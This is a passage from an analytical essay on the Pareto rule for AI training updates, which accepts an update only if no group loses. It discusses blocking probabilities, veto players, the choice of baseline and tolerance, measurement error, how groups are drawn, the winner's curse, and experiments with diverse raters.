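James Wendel proved a theorem in the early 1960s that answers this question when the groups' ideals are scattered symmetrically around the initial model. We can picture it by drawing a line through the model for each group, at right angles to the direction of that group's ideal. Small steps to the ideal's side of the line help the group, and small steps to the other side hurt it.

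Three such lines divide the plane into six sectors, each with its own pattern of gainers and losers. Three groups have eight conceivable patterns, so two never occur. If each ideal is as likely to lie in one direction as in the opposite one, there is a 1/4 chance that the pattern in which everyone gains is one of those two, in which case the rule blocks every update. Ten lines make only 20 sectors, while ten groups have 1,024 conceivable patterns, so the probability of a block rises to 98%.

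Tikhomirov (2023), in *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin*, states the theorem for any number of dimensions. With n groups and d behaviours that the developer can adjust, the probability of a block is

1 − [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2^(n−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates the formula in terms of coin tosses. The probability that some direction helps everyone equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair tosses. With 10 groups and 10 behaviours, that means at most 9 heads in 9 tosses, which is certain. With 20 groups and 10 behaviours, it means at most 9 heads in 19 tosses, which has a probability of one half.

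| Groups | 2 behaviours | 5 behaviours | 10 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

The chance of a block is always one half when there are twice as many groups as behaviours, and Tikhomirov shows that the change around this point becomes abrupt as the numbers grow. With 100 groups, the chance is about 98% for 40 behaviours and 2% for 60.

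The theorem requires that each ideal be as likely to lie in any given direction from the model as in the opposite one. It also requires that any d of the directions be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The usual statement adds that the ideals must be independent of each other. According to *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026), Wendel's original version has the weaker condition that reversing any one group's direction, while leaving the others alone, produces an equally likely arrangement.

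Even this weaker condition is hard to meet, because real groups share many wishes. Nobody wants garbled answers, for example, so if the initial model garbles them, most ideals lie on the same side of it, which makes a block less likely. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a 2001 result by Wagner and Welzl that Wendel's formula gives the highest possible probability of a block when ideals are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The percentages in the table are therefore a worst case for such groups.

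However, enough groups can make a block likely even when their ideals are scattered unevenly around the initial model. Hayakawa and colleagues measure how far off-centre a starting point is by α, the smallest share of the population of ideals on one side of any line through it. They prove that if the developer can adjust d behaviours and there are at least 3d/α groups, the probability of a block exceeds 1 − 1/2^d. With two behaviours and an α of 10%, 60 groups are enough to make a block more than 75% likely. The initial model can avoid a block however many groups are added only if α is zero, meaning that it lies at or beyond the edge of the population of ideals.

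A model fresh from pretraining may be in that position. Li and colleagues' starting model, for example, could improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But a developer might first train the model on everyone's average preferences and only then adopt the Pareto rule. In the example, minimising the average squared distance from the ideals puts the model at their mean, (5, 4). The mean is always in the hull, so the rule would preserve the compromise that averaging had produced, including any neglect of small groups.

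### Why context gives a model more room

The rule is likely to block every change when there are many groups and few adjustable behaviours, but a model that can answer differently in different contexts has more behaviours to adjust. Suppose a group of programmers wants a caution level of 5 in medical answers and 2 in programming answers, while a group of patients wants 8 and 5. If the model must use one level for both subjects, the programmers prefer 3.5 and the patients prefer 6.5, so a model at 5 can't move closer to one group's preference without moving away from the other's. If the level can vary by subject, the developer can raise it to 6 in medical answers and lower it to 4 in programming answers. Each group's straight-line distance from its ideal pair of levels then falls from 3 to 2.24.

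By Wendel's formula, ten groups that disagree about caution and directness face a 98% chance of a block. If the model can vary both behaviours separately in five subjects, there are ten behaviours and the chance drops to zero. But this requires the groups' wishes to vary from subject to subject. If each group wants the same caution and directness everywhere, and the model starts out behaving the same way in all five subjects, the ideals still lie on a plane and the extra behaviours don't reduce the chance of a block. Personalised models can reduce it further because they can give each group its own answers.

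A language model has billions of parameters and can respond to many different contexts, so I expect exact blocks to be much rarer than in the example on the plane. But the formula only shows whether a shared improvement exists, and that improvement may be tiny. If ten groups want changes at right angles to each other, a step that helps them all equally moves each group toward its ideal at 1/√10, or about 32%, of the rate of a step made for that group alone. The rate is lower still if their wishes partly conflict. With too little data, a gain that small can easily fail a statistical test, and the developer then rejects the update even though it helps every group.

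Adding more behaviours does not remove the dependence on the starting point either. Ten stakeholders' ideal points in a ten-dimensional space still have a convex hull, and the model still stops when it reaches that hull.

### Every group has a veto

Under the Pareto rule, every group is a veto player, which Tsebelis (2000) defines in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Writing about governments, he argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferred policies move further apart.

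However, an extra veto player makes no difference if its ideal lies within the convex hull of the others' ideals. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. If the others' ideals are all nearer to a new policy than to the old one, they lie on the same side of the line halfway between the two. Every point in their hull lies on that side too, so the extra player also prefers the new policy.

In the example, the triangle covers 18% of the ten-by-ten plane. Adding a fourth group whose ideal is (5, 4) leaves the blocked region unchanged, but adding one whose ideal is (9, 9) expands it to 31.5% of the plane. The larger region includes the model at (7, 6), which the developer could otherwise have improved further. How much the rule blocks therefore depends heavily on whether the developer recognises groups with unusual wishes, which are often the groups that most need protection when wishes are averaged.

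Tsebelis's main example of how vetoes block change is the European Union. For years, its Council of Ministers in practice decided by unanimity, so every government had a veto. The Single European Act, signed in the mid-1980s, introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This fits his theory, although the new voting rule doesn't explain all of the change, because the Act also committed the governments to completing the market.

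A veto is weaker when the player holding it is a group. Tsebelis places the policy status quo in the United States inside the triangle formed by the preferred policies of the president, the House and the Senate. No change would be possible if each chamber had a single preferred policy, but different majorities can form within a chamber, so small changes sometimes get through. He uses this to explain why limited health reforms passed after President Clinton's ambitious plan had failed. Similarly, if a developer measures only the average satisfaction of a group of users, an update can pass even though some members of the group lose.

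Whoever proposes changes has an advantage, because they can pick their favourite among those that every veto player will accept. In AI training, the developer makes the proposals. The rule allows the developer to move the model in small steps from (5, 0) to (5, 2), which brings it 0.61 nearer to A's and B's ideals and 2 nearer to C's. It also allows the developer to jump directly to (5, 4), which leaves A and B as well off as they were at (5, 0) and brings the model 4 nearer to C's ideal.

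Blocking updates can also shift power elsewhere. Tsebelis observes that when a political system can't produce change, judges and bureaucrats may make policy instead. If groups keep vetoing a developer's training updates, the developer could rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or replace the model. The groups' vetoes would not apply to those changes unless the rule covered them.

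### One person with several criteria

Economists have arrived at a similar rule while studying why people stick with what they have. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) summarises a model that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, in which a person can't settle on a single probability for an uncertain event and considers several. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, they keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under all of these probabilities.

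For example, a farmer may think the chance of a wet summer is between 30% and 60%. A new seed earns 10 more than the old one in a wet summer and 6 less in a dry one. Switching to it loses 1.2 on average if the chance is 30% and gains 3.6 if it is 60%. The farmer therefore keeps the old seed. But a farmer with the same beliefs who already used the new seed would keep that one, because switching back would lose 3.6 on average if the chance were 60%.

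Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, derive this kind of behaviour without any uncertainty. They assume that people choose consistently as long as their status quo is the same, that an option someone would switch to becomes their only choice once they have it, and that a status quo with nothing to recommend it has no influence. If the number of options is finite, they prove, such a person behaves as if they scored each option on several criteria u₁, …, uₖ. With no status quo, they choose the option with the highest total. With status quo x, they choose the highest total among the options y for which

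uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i.

If we replace the criteria with groups, this is the Pareto rule together with a way of choosing among the updates that it permits. The step from one person to many is a natural one, since Hill (2018) notes that preferences which leave some options unranked arise naturally in groups. In the example, a developer who followed this procedure would minimise the total distance from the three ideals, which requires comparing gains and losses across groups, but only among updates that hurt nobody. The results again depend on the starting point:

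| Initial model | Final model | Distance from A and from B | Distance from C | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5, 3.73) | 3.46 each | 4.27 | 11.20 |
| (5, 3) | (5, 3) | 3.16 each | 5.00 | 11.32 |
| (5, 10) | (5, 6) | 5.00 each | 2.00 | 12.00 |

All three groups like (5, 0) less than (5, 3), but starting from (5, 0) leads to a better total. It also leads to a better result for C, so C would have a reason to want an initial model that every group likes less.

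Masatlioglu and Ok's framework can also include a tolerance. In one example, a consumer accepts losing up to a fixed amount of each good. As these amounts grow, the consumer's choices approach those of someone who ignores the status quo.

A single person can rationally demand an improvement on every criterion, so comparing the rule to one person's choice makes it look reasonable. But the farmer bears any loss from their own caution and may resolve the doubt by learning more about the weather. When groups want different things, more information may not help, and the groups that wanted a change bear the loss when a different group vetoes it.

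### Is it a defect if every move would hurt someone?

A defender of the rule can reply that blocking updates at a Pareto optimal point is acceptable, because any update from there that helps one group makes another worse off, and the rule protects the group that would lose. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule wastes improvements. If the developer's search and measurements are good enough, the rule stops the model only when the groups' interests conflict.

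Saying that every move would hurt someone is a poor answer to the charge of entrenchment, because this is true at every point in the hull. If the model starts at A's ideal, (2, 2), every move hurts A, even though the model is 6 away from B's ideal and 6.71 away from C's. If it starts at B's ideal, every move hurts B. The defence would justify staying in both cases, so it can't show that either is a good place to be. Whichever group the initial model happened to suit gets its way. Which group that is depends on the text the model learned from and the developer's earlier choices, and the groups may have had no say in either.

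The rule can also keep the model in place when people's preferences change. Miller notes that when there is a large set of options that no vote can defeat, a system becomes unresponsive to changing preferences and can end up in gridlock. If C's ideal directness fell from 8 to 4, the mean of the three ideals would drop from (5, 4) to (5, 2.67). A model at (5, 3) would still lie inside the new, smaller triangle, so it would not move. Whether that is bad depends on how good the model was to begin with, as Tsebelis says of political stability in general.

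A stronger defence is that weaker rules may never stop moving the model. If any two of the three groups could approve an update, B and C would move the model from (5, 2) to (6.5, 4), A and C would then move it to (4, 5), and A and B would move it back to (5, 2). The Pareto rule prevents such cycles, because a series of changes that each help somebody and hurt nobody can't return the model to where it started.

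Preventing cycles doesn't always take unanimity, however. Miller describes Joseph Greenberg's theorem that, with d dimensions, there is always an option that no other can defeat if a change needs the support of more than d/(d + 1) of the voters. With ten groups and two behaviours, requiring seven groups to agree is enough. A lower threshold often works too. In a computer-generated legislature with 435 members and two dimensions, Miller found such an option even when a change needed only 230 votes, 12 more than a bare majority. But the share needed to guarantee stability rises with the number of behaviours, and with ten groups and nine behaviours only unanimity guarantees it. By Wendel's formula, the chance of a complete block in that case is 1 in 512, so the veto is least likely to freeze the initial model when the argument from stability is strongest.

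## Worse off than which model, and how would anyone know?

In the example of the plane with three groups, suppose training starts at (5, 0) and moves in small steps towards C's ideal. If the developer checks each step against the current model, training stops at (5, 2). If the developer checks each step against the initial model instead, training can continue to (5, 4), because A and B are allowed to lose what they gained on the way. Both checks count even the smallest loss and differ only in which model they measure it from.

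### Three baselines for a series of updates

Hamm and Zhang compare three baselines. The first is the current model's scores, which change with every accepted update. The second is the initial model's scores, which they call the start and which stay fixed. The third is the records, the best level each score has reached in any accepted model so far, which never fall. The records may come from different models, so possibly no single model has ever reached all of them at once.

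With exact scores and no tolerance, the current model always holds every record, because no accepted update has lowered anything. Checks against the current model and against the records then agree, and both are stricter than checks against the start. A tolerance changes this order. The table shows how far each check lets the developer take the model from (5, 0) straight up towards C's ideal, (5, 8):

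| Baseline | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | (5, 2) | (5, 8) |
| Start | (5, 4) | (5, 4.18) |
| Records | (5, 2) | (5, 2.78) |

With the tolerance, the check against the current model lets the developer move the model all the way to (5, 8). The last part, from (5, 2), takes at least 38 updates. None of them moves the model more than 0.1 farther from A's or B's ideal, but together they move it 3.71 farther from each, which more than doubles the distance.

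A move shorter than 0.1 can't change any group's distance by more than 0.1, so this check allows every such move that benefits at least one group. A series of these moves could take the model from A's ideal to B's, on to C's and back to A's, so the cycles that the Pareto rule was supposed to prevent are possible again. Hamm and Zhang prevent them with a second condition, which requires each update to raise the average score by a set margin. An average that keeps rising can't return to an earlier value. But when the scores belong to groups of people, this condition weighs one group's gain against another's loss, and avoiding that was one of the attractions of the Pareto rule.

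### How small losses add up

With a tolerance of 0.05 and the current model as the baseline, each accepted update can lower the same score by 0.05. After ten updates, that score may have fallen by half of a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The margin limits the number of updates, since the average can't rise above 1, but that limit is often too high to help. If the average starts at 0.4 and must rise by 0.02 each time, 30 updates are possible, and 30 losses of 0.05 add up to more than the whole scale.

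Checking each new model against the initial one limits a stakeholder's total loss to the tolerance plus twice the largest measurement error, however many updates the developer accepts. The error counts twice because it can affect both models' scores. Suppose the initial model's true score is 0.80, but the developer measures 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.02, a new model needs a measured score of 0.73. A model with a true score of 0.68 just passes if the developer measures it 0.05 too high, and the true loss is 0.12. Checking against each stakeholder's best score so far gives the same guarantee relative to the best level reached. Multi-objective SPIBB also uses a fixed baseline, but its guarantee covers a single new policy, while Hamm and Zhang's covers every model in a series.

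They illustrate the difference with two task categories, a tolerance of 0.02 and exact scores. Six updates raise the first category from 0.50 to 0.80. The developer then considers 25 more, each of which would raise the average by 0.008 but lower the first category by 0.019:

| Baseline | Accepted out of 25 | Final score, first category | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 25 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
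| Start | 16 | 0.496 | 0.578 |
| Records | 1 | 0.781 | 0.458 |

This kind of gradual decline can also happen in drug approval, where researchers call it bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug has to be no more than slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, quality can slip a little every time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same danger in diagnostic software. Its definition of an acceptable update is the Pareto rule with a tolerance.

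The simulated software had two measures, the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared, each with a tolerance of 0.05. In one simulation, every new version lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. When each version had to pass a test against the last approved one, both measures fell from 0.79 to about 0.72. When the test was against the initial version instead, both ended at 0.78.

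The result reversed when the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. Tests against the initial version, which scored 0.70 on both measures, let the manufacturer undo earlier gains, and the software ended at 0.75. Tests against the last approved version kept it at 0.80. Feng and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that compared each proposal with every version approved so far, which is close to using records. This policy did well in both simulations, with the software ending at about 0.78 and 0.80.

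### What the checks protected and what they cost

Hamm and Zhang tested the baselines on three simulated systems: a set of 64 skills that could be on or off, a point in an eight-dimensional space, and a prompt with up to 40 rules from a list of 120. Each system had six task categories with initial scores between 0.20 and 0.60. In every run, they proposed 300 random edits and tested them on 100 questions per category, with a tolerance of 0.05. They counted a category as lost if its true score was ever more than 0.2 below its initial score.

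The table gives the results when edits that helped one category were most likely to hurt others. Each cell shows the share of 500 runs that lost a category, followed by the average gain in score. All four rules also required the average to rise by two standard errors. A standard error is the typical error in an estimate.

| Baseline for each category | Skills | Point | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82%, 0.12 | 27%, 0.35 | 25%, 0.10 |
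| Current model | 58%, 0.08 | 20%, 0.35 | 24%, 0.10 |
| Start | 0%, 0.02 | 1%, 0.31 | 1%, 0.05 |
| Records | 0%, 0.02 | 0%, 0.23 | 0%, 0.03 |

Checks against the current model protected the categories only a little better than no checks, and the protection weakened as edits accumulated. After 100 edits, 5% to 15% of the runs had lost a category, and after 300 edits, 20% to 58% had.

Using the start or the records as the baseline prevented almost all of these losses, but progress nearly stopped in two of the three systems. In the skills system, the start baseline blocked every edit, even with exact scores, although keeping any edit that raised the average gained 0.19. The system could therefore have improved a good deal at some category's expense. When the categories didn't conflict, the checks didn't reduce improvement in the skills and point systems, where every rule gained about 0.6.

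Hamm and Zhang also tested the strictest form of the rule, with no tolerance and the current model as the baseline. At a medium level of conflict, it protected every category almost perfectly but gained only 0.08, 0.53 and 0.03 in the three systems. With the starting model as the baseline and a tolerance of 0.05, the rule gained 0.46, 0.58 and 0.16 and lost a category in at most about 1% of runs. As on the plane, it helps to let a party lose some of what it has gained since the start.

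Their experiment with a language model used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both to answer questions and to rewrite its own instructions. The questions covered six kinds of problem, including multiplication, counting animals' legs and simple geometry. Each run had 50 proposed rewrites, and there were 15 runs per rule:

| Baseline for each category | Runs that lost a category | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
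| None, reused test questions | 7 of 15 | 0.44 |
| None, fresh questions and a margin | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Current model | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |
| Start | 0 of 15 | 0.37 |
| Records | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |

Thirteen of the 30 runs without category checks lost a category, but none of the 30 that checked against the start or the records did. In one run, a single rewrite raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. We can't tell from this experiment whether checks against the current model are worse than checks against the start, because these runs accepted only about four or five rewrites each, too few for small losses to build up.

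These were categories of tasks, not groups of people, and the researchers edited a prompt instead of training the model's weights, so I expect the results to carry over only in part. One prompt can describe a good method for every kind of problem, so arithmetic and geometry don't have to compete. In all 13 runs that lost a category, later rewrites brought it back above its initial score. But if two groups want opposite things from the same answer, no later update can satisfy both. The conflict-heavy simulations, where the checks nearly stopped progress, may therefore be a better guide to groups of people than the experiment with Qwen. Also, no program can judge a person's satisfaction the way one could mark each of Qwen's answers right or wrong.

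### Ten groups and no room for error

Even with a suitable baseline, the developer has only estimates of how an update affects each group. Suppose ten groups rate an update that changes nothing for any of them. If the errors are independent and each group is as likely to appear to gain as to lose, the chance that none appears to lose is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A rule with no tolerance for estimated losses would reject the update about 99.9% of the time.

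The developer loses little by rejecting a useless update, but the same test often rejects real improvements too. If each of the ten groups truly gains one standard error, each estimate has an 84% chance of being positive. The chance that all ten are positive is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so an update that helps everyone is rejected 82% of the time. It is still rejected 21% of the time if every group gains two standard errors, and 1% of the time if every group gains three. The developer needs nine times as many ratings to turn a gain of one standard error into a gain of three. False rejections are somewhat rarer if all the groups rate the same answers, because their errors then tend to go in the same direction.

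Hamm and Zhang give a formula for how many ratings a guarantee requires. For K groups, m models and scores between 0 and 1, with n ratings per group for each model, the chance that any estimate is off by more than

ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / 2n)

is at most δ. A developer who compares two models for ten groups and wants every error to be at most 0.05, with 95% confidence, has K = 10, m = 2 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(800) is about 6.68, and n has to be 6.68/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,340 ratings per group for each model. To reduce the error to 0.01, the developer would need about 33,400. And an error of 0.05 in each of two scores can make their difference wrong by 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, the developer could promise each group only that it won't lose more than 0.15.

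This formula covers the worst case, so fewer ratings will often be enough. Testing both models on the same questions also helps. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and the models differ on only 10 of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. It would be about 7 points if each model answered a separate set of 100 questions and got around half of them right. But some version of the problem remains, because every group has to pass.

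### Who has to prove what

When the ratings don't settle whether a group has lost, the developer has to decide where the burden of proof lies. It can reject the update unless the data show that no group has lost more than the tolerance, or accept it unless the data show that some group has lost.

The two policies hardly differ for a group with plenty of ratings, but they differ enormously for a small one. Suppose that individual ratings of the change vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the developer uses one-sided tests with 95% confidence, and the tolerance under "prove no harm" is 0.02:

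| Ratings from the group | "No harm proved" accepts an update that costs the group 0.05 | "Prove no harm" rejects an update that leaves the group unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 5,000 | almost never | 3% of the time |

Accepting an update unless harm is proved favours the developer and the groups that stand to gain. A small group has a veto in theory, but it rarely has enough data to prove harm and use it. This defeats the purpose of a rule meant to protect minorities, since losses are hardest to detect among the people most likely to be outvoted.

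Requiring proof that an update does no harm favours the baseline model more than it favours the small group. With 50 ratings, this rule would reject two thirds of the updates that truly raise that group's score by 0.05. The group then keeps a worse model because there are too few ratings to prove that a better one is safe. A larger group that wanted the same update loses too. A lack of data can therefore entrench the baseline even when everyone's interests agree.

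Strict tests may delay improvements rather than block them permanently. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software kept improving as it learned from more patients, and both measures tended to rise together. Strict tests rejected many small improvements, but the total improvement eventually became large enough to detect. The share of healthy patients cleared ended at about 0.95 under the strict policy and 0.96 when the manufacturer could release every version. Averaged over the whole period, however, the shares were 0.86 and 0.93, so patients had worse software under the strict policy for much of the time.

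A developer can also shift the burden without saying so. Hamm and Zhang lowered each fixed baseline by one standard error in their experiments, so that an unusually high estimate wouldn't make it too strict. The standard error can be as large as 0.05 with 100 questions, which doubles the effective tolerance, and as large as 0.10 with 25. They used the same number of questions for every category, but if groups supplied different numbers of ratings, this adjustment would protect the groups with the least data least.

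I think the developer should bear the burden of proof when a loss would be serious, provided that it also collects enough ratings to meet that burden. Without enough ratings, requiring proof mostly keeps the initial model in place. An estimate's precision depends on the number of ratings and hardly at all on the group's share of users, so a group that makes up 1% of users can supply 5,000 ratings if the developer recruits enough of its members.

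### Where one group ends and another begins

All of this takes the list of groups as given, but somebody has to draw it up. Suppose an update changes satisfaction as follows, and the four kinds of user are equally numerous:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Young | +4 | −2 |
| Old | −2 | +4 |

If the developer divides users by age or by where they live, both groups gain 1 on average. But if the developer uses age and place together, two of the four groups lose 2 on average, and the rule rejects the update. With exact scores, splitting a group can only make the rule stricter, because a group can't lose on average if none of its parts do. If the developer keeps splitting until each person is a separate group, every individual has a veto.

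Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, found such hidden losses in data about adults' incomes. They compared a model that knew people's sex, race and immigration status with a generic model that didn't. On data not used in training, the extra information reduced the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3% but increased it for six of the eight groups, in one case from 21.6% to 24.4%. The smallest group, with about 250 people in each half of the data, appeared to gain 1.1 points in the training half but lost 1.2 points in the other.

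Dividing users more finely therefore reveals more losses but leaves fewer people in each group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics create 1,024 groups, so a panel of 100,000 people would average fewer than 100 per group. Even if every group's true gain were three standard errors, a rule with no tolerance for measured losses would reject the update 75% of the time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that better statistics can't fully solve this. They consider tests that should pass a model if it raises every group's accuracy by at least ε and fail it if any group loses. With d groups of m people each, the chance of passing a bad model and the chance of failing a good one add up, in the worst case, to at least

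1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

This bound must apply to the sum of the two chances, not to their average as the paper says, because a test that fails every model has an average of exactly 50%, and the bound can exceed that. With 50,000 people, four yes-or-no characteristics and a required gain of one percentage point, there are 16 groups of 3,125 people, and the sum is at least 53%. With data on all eight billion people and 19 characteristics, it is at least 97%, which is barely better than guessing. The sum may be lower on real data than in the worst case, but the developer can't know that without making assumptions about the people in the groups.

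Adding measures also multiplies the number of tests an update can fail, so ten groups and two measures make twenty tests. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) compares the quality of a model's explanations as well as its predictions, and either can improve for a group while the other gets worse.

When scores are estimated, an extra group can block an update by bad luck, because the developer has one more noisy result to check. This is true even of a group whose ideal lies inside the convex hull of the others' ideals, which would add nothing to their vetoes if scores were exact. So a developer who wants to keep the current model could list many small groups, and one who wants to change it could merge the likely losers with the likely winners. Fixing the list before anyone sees the results prevents the worst of this manipulation, but it doesn't settle which groups belong on the list.

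### Lucky scores

Developers usually try many updates and keep the ones that score best. Some of those scored well by luck, so the scores of the kept updates are too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose an update is truly worse than the current model by one standard error. It will seem better about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured improvement averages about half a standard error.

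Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, most of the new versions made the model worse. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

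Selection can also make a model hard to replace. If the current model won partly by luck, its score on the test questions is too high, and every later version has to beat that inflated score on the same questions. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found signs of it. With 16 questions, the gains of versions that replaced an already selected one were overstated by 5.2 points on average, about half the 9.7 points expected with fresh questions. This is consistent with the current version's inflated score cancelling some of the new version's luck, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In a test with only three runs, drawing fresh questions every round didn't improve the final result.

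A record baseline is especially prone to lock-in because it keeps the highest estimate for every group. Suppose a group's true score stays the same through ten accepted updates. The highest of its eleven independent estimates, counting the initial one, will on average be about 1.6 standard errors too high. Without a tolerance, the rule would then reject most updates that leave the group as well off as before. A start baseline has a similar problem, because an initial estimate that is too high or too low makes the group's veto too strong or too weak for the whole run.

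Stricter tests led to worse results in Hu and Tang's study. When they required a statistically significant gain on 16 questions before accepting a new version, the two models they tested on question classification ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than when they kept whichever version scored better. Those tests used a single average score. The Pareto rule adds a separate test for every group, so it could well miss more improvements.

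Hu and Tang got a better estimate by scoring the initial and current versions on 64 separate questions that nobody had used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. To apply the Pareto rule, the developer would need a set like this for every group, and an error of 5.7 points is still larger than a tolerance of 5.

The questions also have to stay hidden from whoever designs the updates. In one of Hamm and Zhang's simulations, the editor could tailor its changes to the test questions, and 68% of runs lost a category despite a check against the starting model. When the questions were hidden, almost none did. A developer who learns only whether each update passed can reuse a hidden set, but it has to be large. By Hamm and Zhang's formula, a guarantee for ten groups over 100 decisions, with errors of at most 0.05,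 requires about 2,260 fresh questions per group at each decision, or 226,000 per group in total. A single reusable set would need about 11,500 per group if the developer accepts up to ten updates. The reusable set is better when a program marks the answers, because it needs far fewer questions overall. But if people rate the answers, fresh questions mean less work, because raters would judge about 2,260 answers per group for each new model instead of 11,500.

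## What have experiments with diverse raters and values shown?

To test the Pareto rule directly, researchers would recruit several groups of people, have each group rate the model's answers throughout training, and discard every update that left any group less satisfied than the baseline. The same people would then compare the final model with one trained on their average ratings. No experiment discussed here did all of this. Some used real raters but filtered the training data instead of testing updates, and others looked for losses among simulated users or measured values. They give indirect evidence on whether shared gains exist and whether requiring them limits how much a model improves.

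### Training only on unanimous ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. The 1,761 answers came from a model without safety training and had about three raters each. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five different ways and trained seven open models on each version by DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1:

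| Ratings used for training | Approximate number | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues don't give the size of the unanimous set, saying only that it has fewer examples. But raters disagreed about 85.3% of the answers on average across the five qualities, which leaves roughly 260 that they agreed on.

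In the last row, training on what everyone agreed about moved the models only a sixth as far as training on everything. This could be entrenchment, but a shortage of data could also explain the whole difference. The filter removed most of the data, and the 260 examples left may change a model very little whatever they contain. Going from one rating per answer to all of them tripled the data and increased the fall in toxicity by 0.096. If dividing the data by three shrinks the fall by the same amount each time, 260 ratings picked at random would have had almost no effect, though two points can't establish a trend.

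Training on a random sample of the same size would separate the two causes. If 260 random answers also reduced toxicity by about 0.04, sample size would explain the result, but if they reduced it by 0.15, the cause would be the restriction to unanimous answers. The random sample should also have the same mix of high and low ratings, because the unanimous answers may mostly be ones that everybody finds harmless, and a model would learn little about toxicity from those. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings in another experiment, but they describe no such control for this one.

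The filter is also much stricter than the Pareto rule. It requires every rater to choose the same point on the scale, so "agree" and "strongly agree" count as a disagreement even though both raters find the answer toxic. It also gives each rater a separate veto. Raters often disagreed with others of the same sex, ethnicity or politics. Agreement within these groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If a developer compared the average satisfaction of women and men instead, much of this disagreement would cancel out.

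Majority voting also did poorly, but we can learn little from that about outvoted minorities. With three raters and five options, all three ratings of an answer often differ, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Their majority vote was therefore close to picking one rater, which explains why the two methods had similar results. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it replaces ratings of 1, 1 and 4 with a 2 and so loses the disagreement. This weakens Ali and colleagues' conclusion that preserving disagreement makes models safer. Both averaging and keeping every rating, the two best methods, give each rating some influence on the result.

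### Who gained from these models?

In the experiment with equal numbers of ratings, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on different groups' feedback. Men's odds of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating had been about 18% lower than women's. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' feedback was 0.046.

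These gaps are small compared with the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings, so the groups probably wanted changes in much the same direction. But the finished models were rated by GPT-4o-mini, using a fixed definition of toxicity, and never by the groups themselves, so we don't know whether men would have liked the model trained on women's ratings less than the original.

The experiments are more informative about the dimension version of the rule. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068. Training on both sets of ratings reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. The rule would accept either model as a replacement for the initial one. But if the developer had already adopted the first model, the rule would reject the second for being more toxic. If the developer had started with the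 second, a rule without a tolerance would reject the first because it scored 0.016 lower on emotional awareness, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Training can also worsen results on measures that nobody asked the raters about. Ali and colleagues gave the models 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-14B, the largest of the seven, answered 56.9% correctly before training and 59.4% after training on all the toxicity ratings. After training on only the unanimous ratings, it answered 51.4% correctly, the largest drop in any of their runs. A rule that covered general knowledge would have rejected this model, even though unanimous data might have seemed the most cautious choice to a developer.

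### Does refusing every loss trap the model?

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that strict methods such as multiple-gradient descent stop training too early. These methods halt at a Pareto stationary point, and reaching a better model from there may require one objective to get worse for a while.

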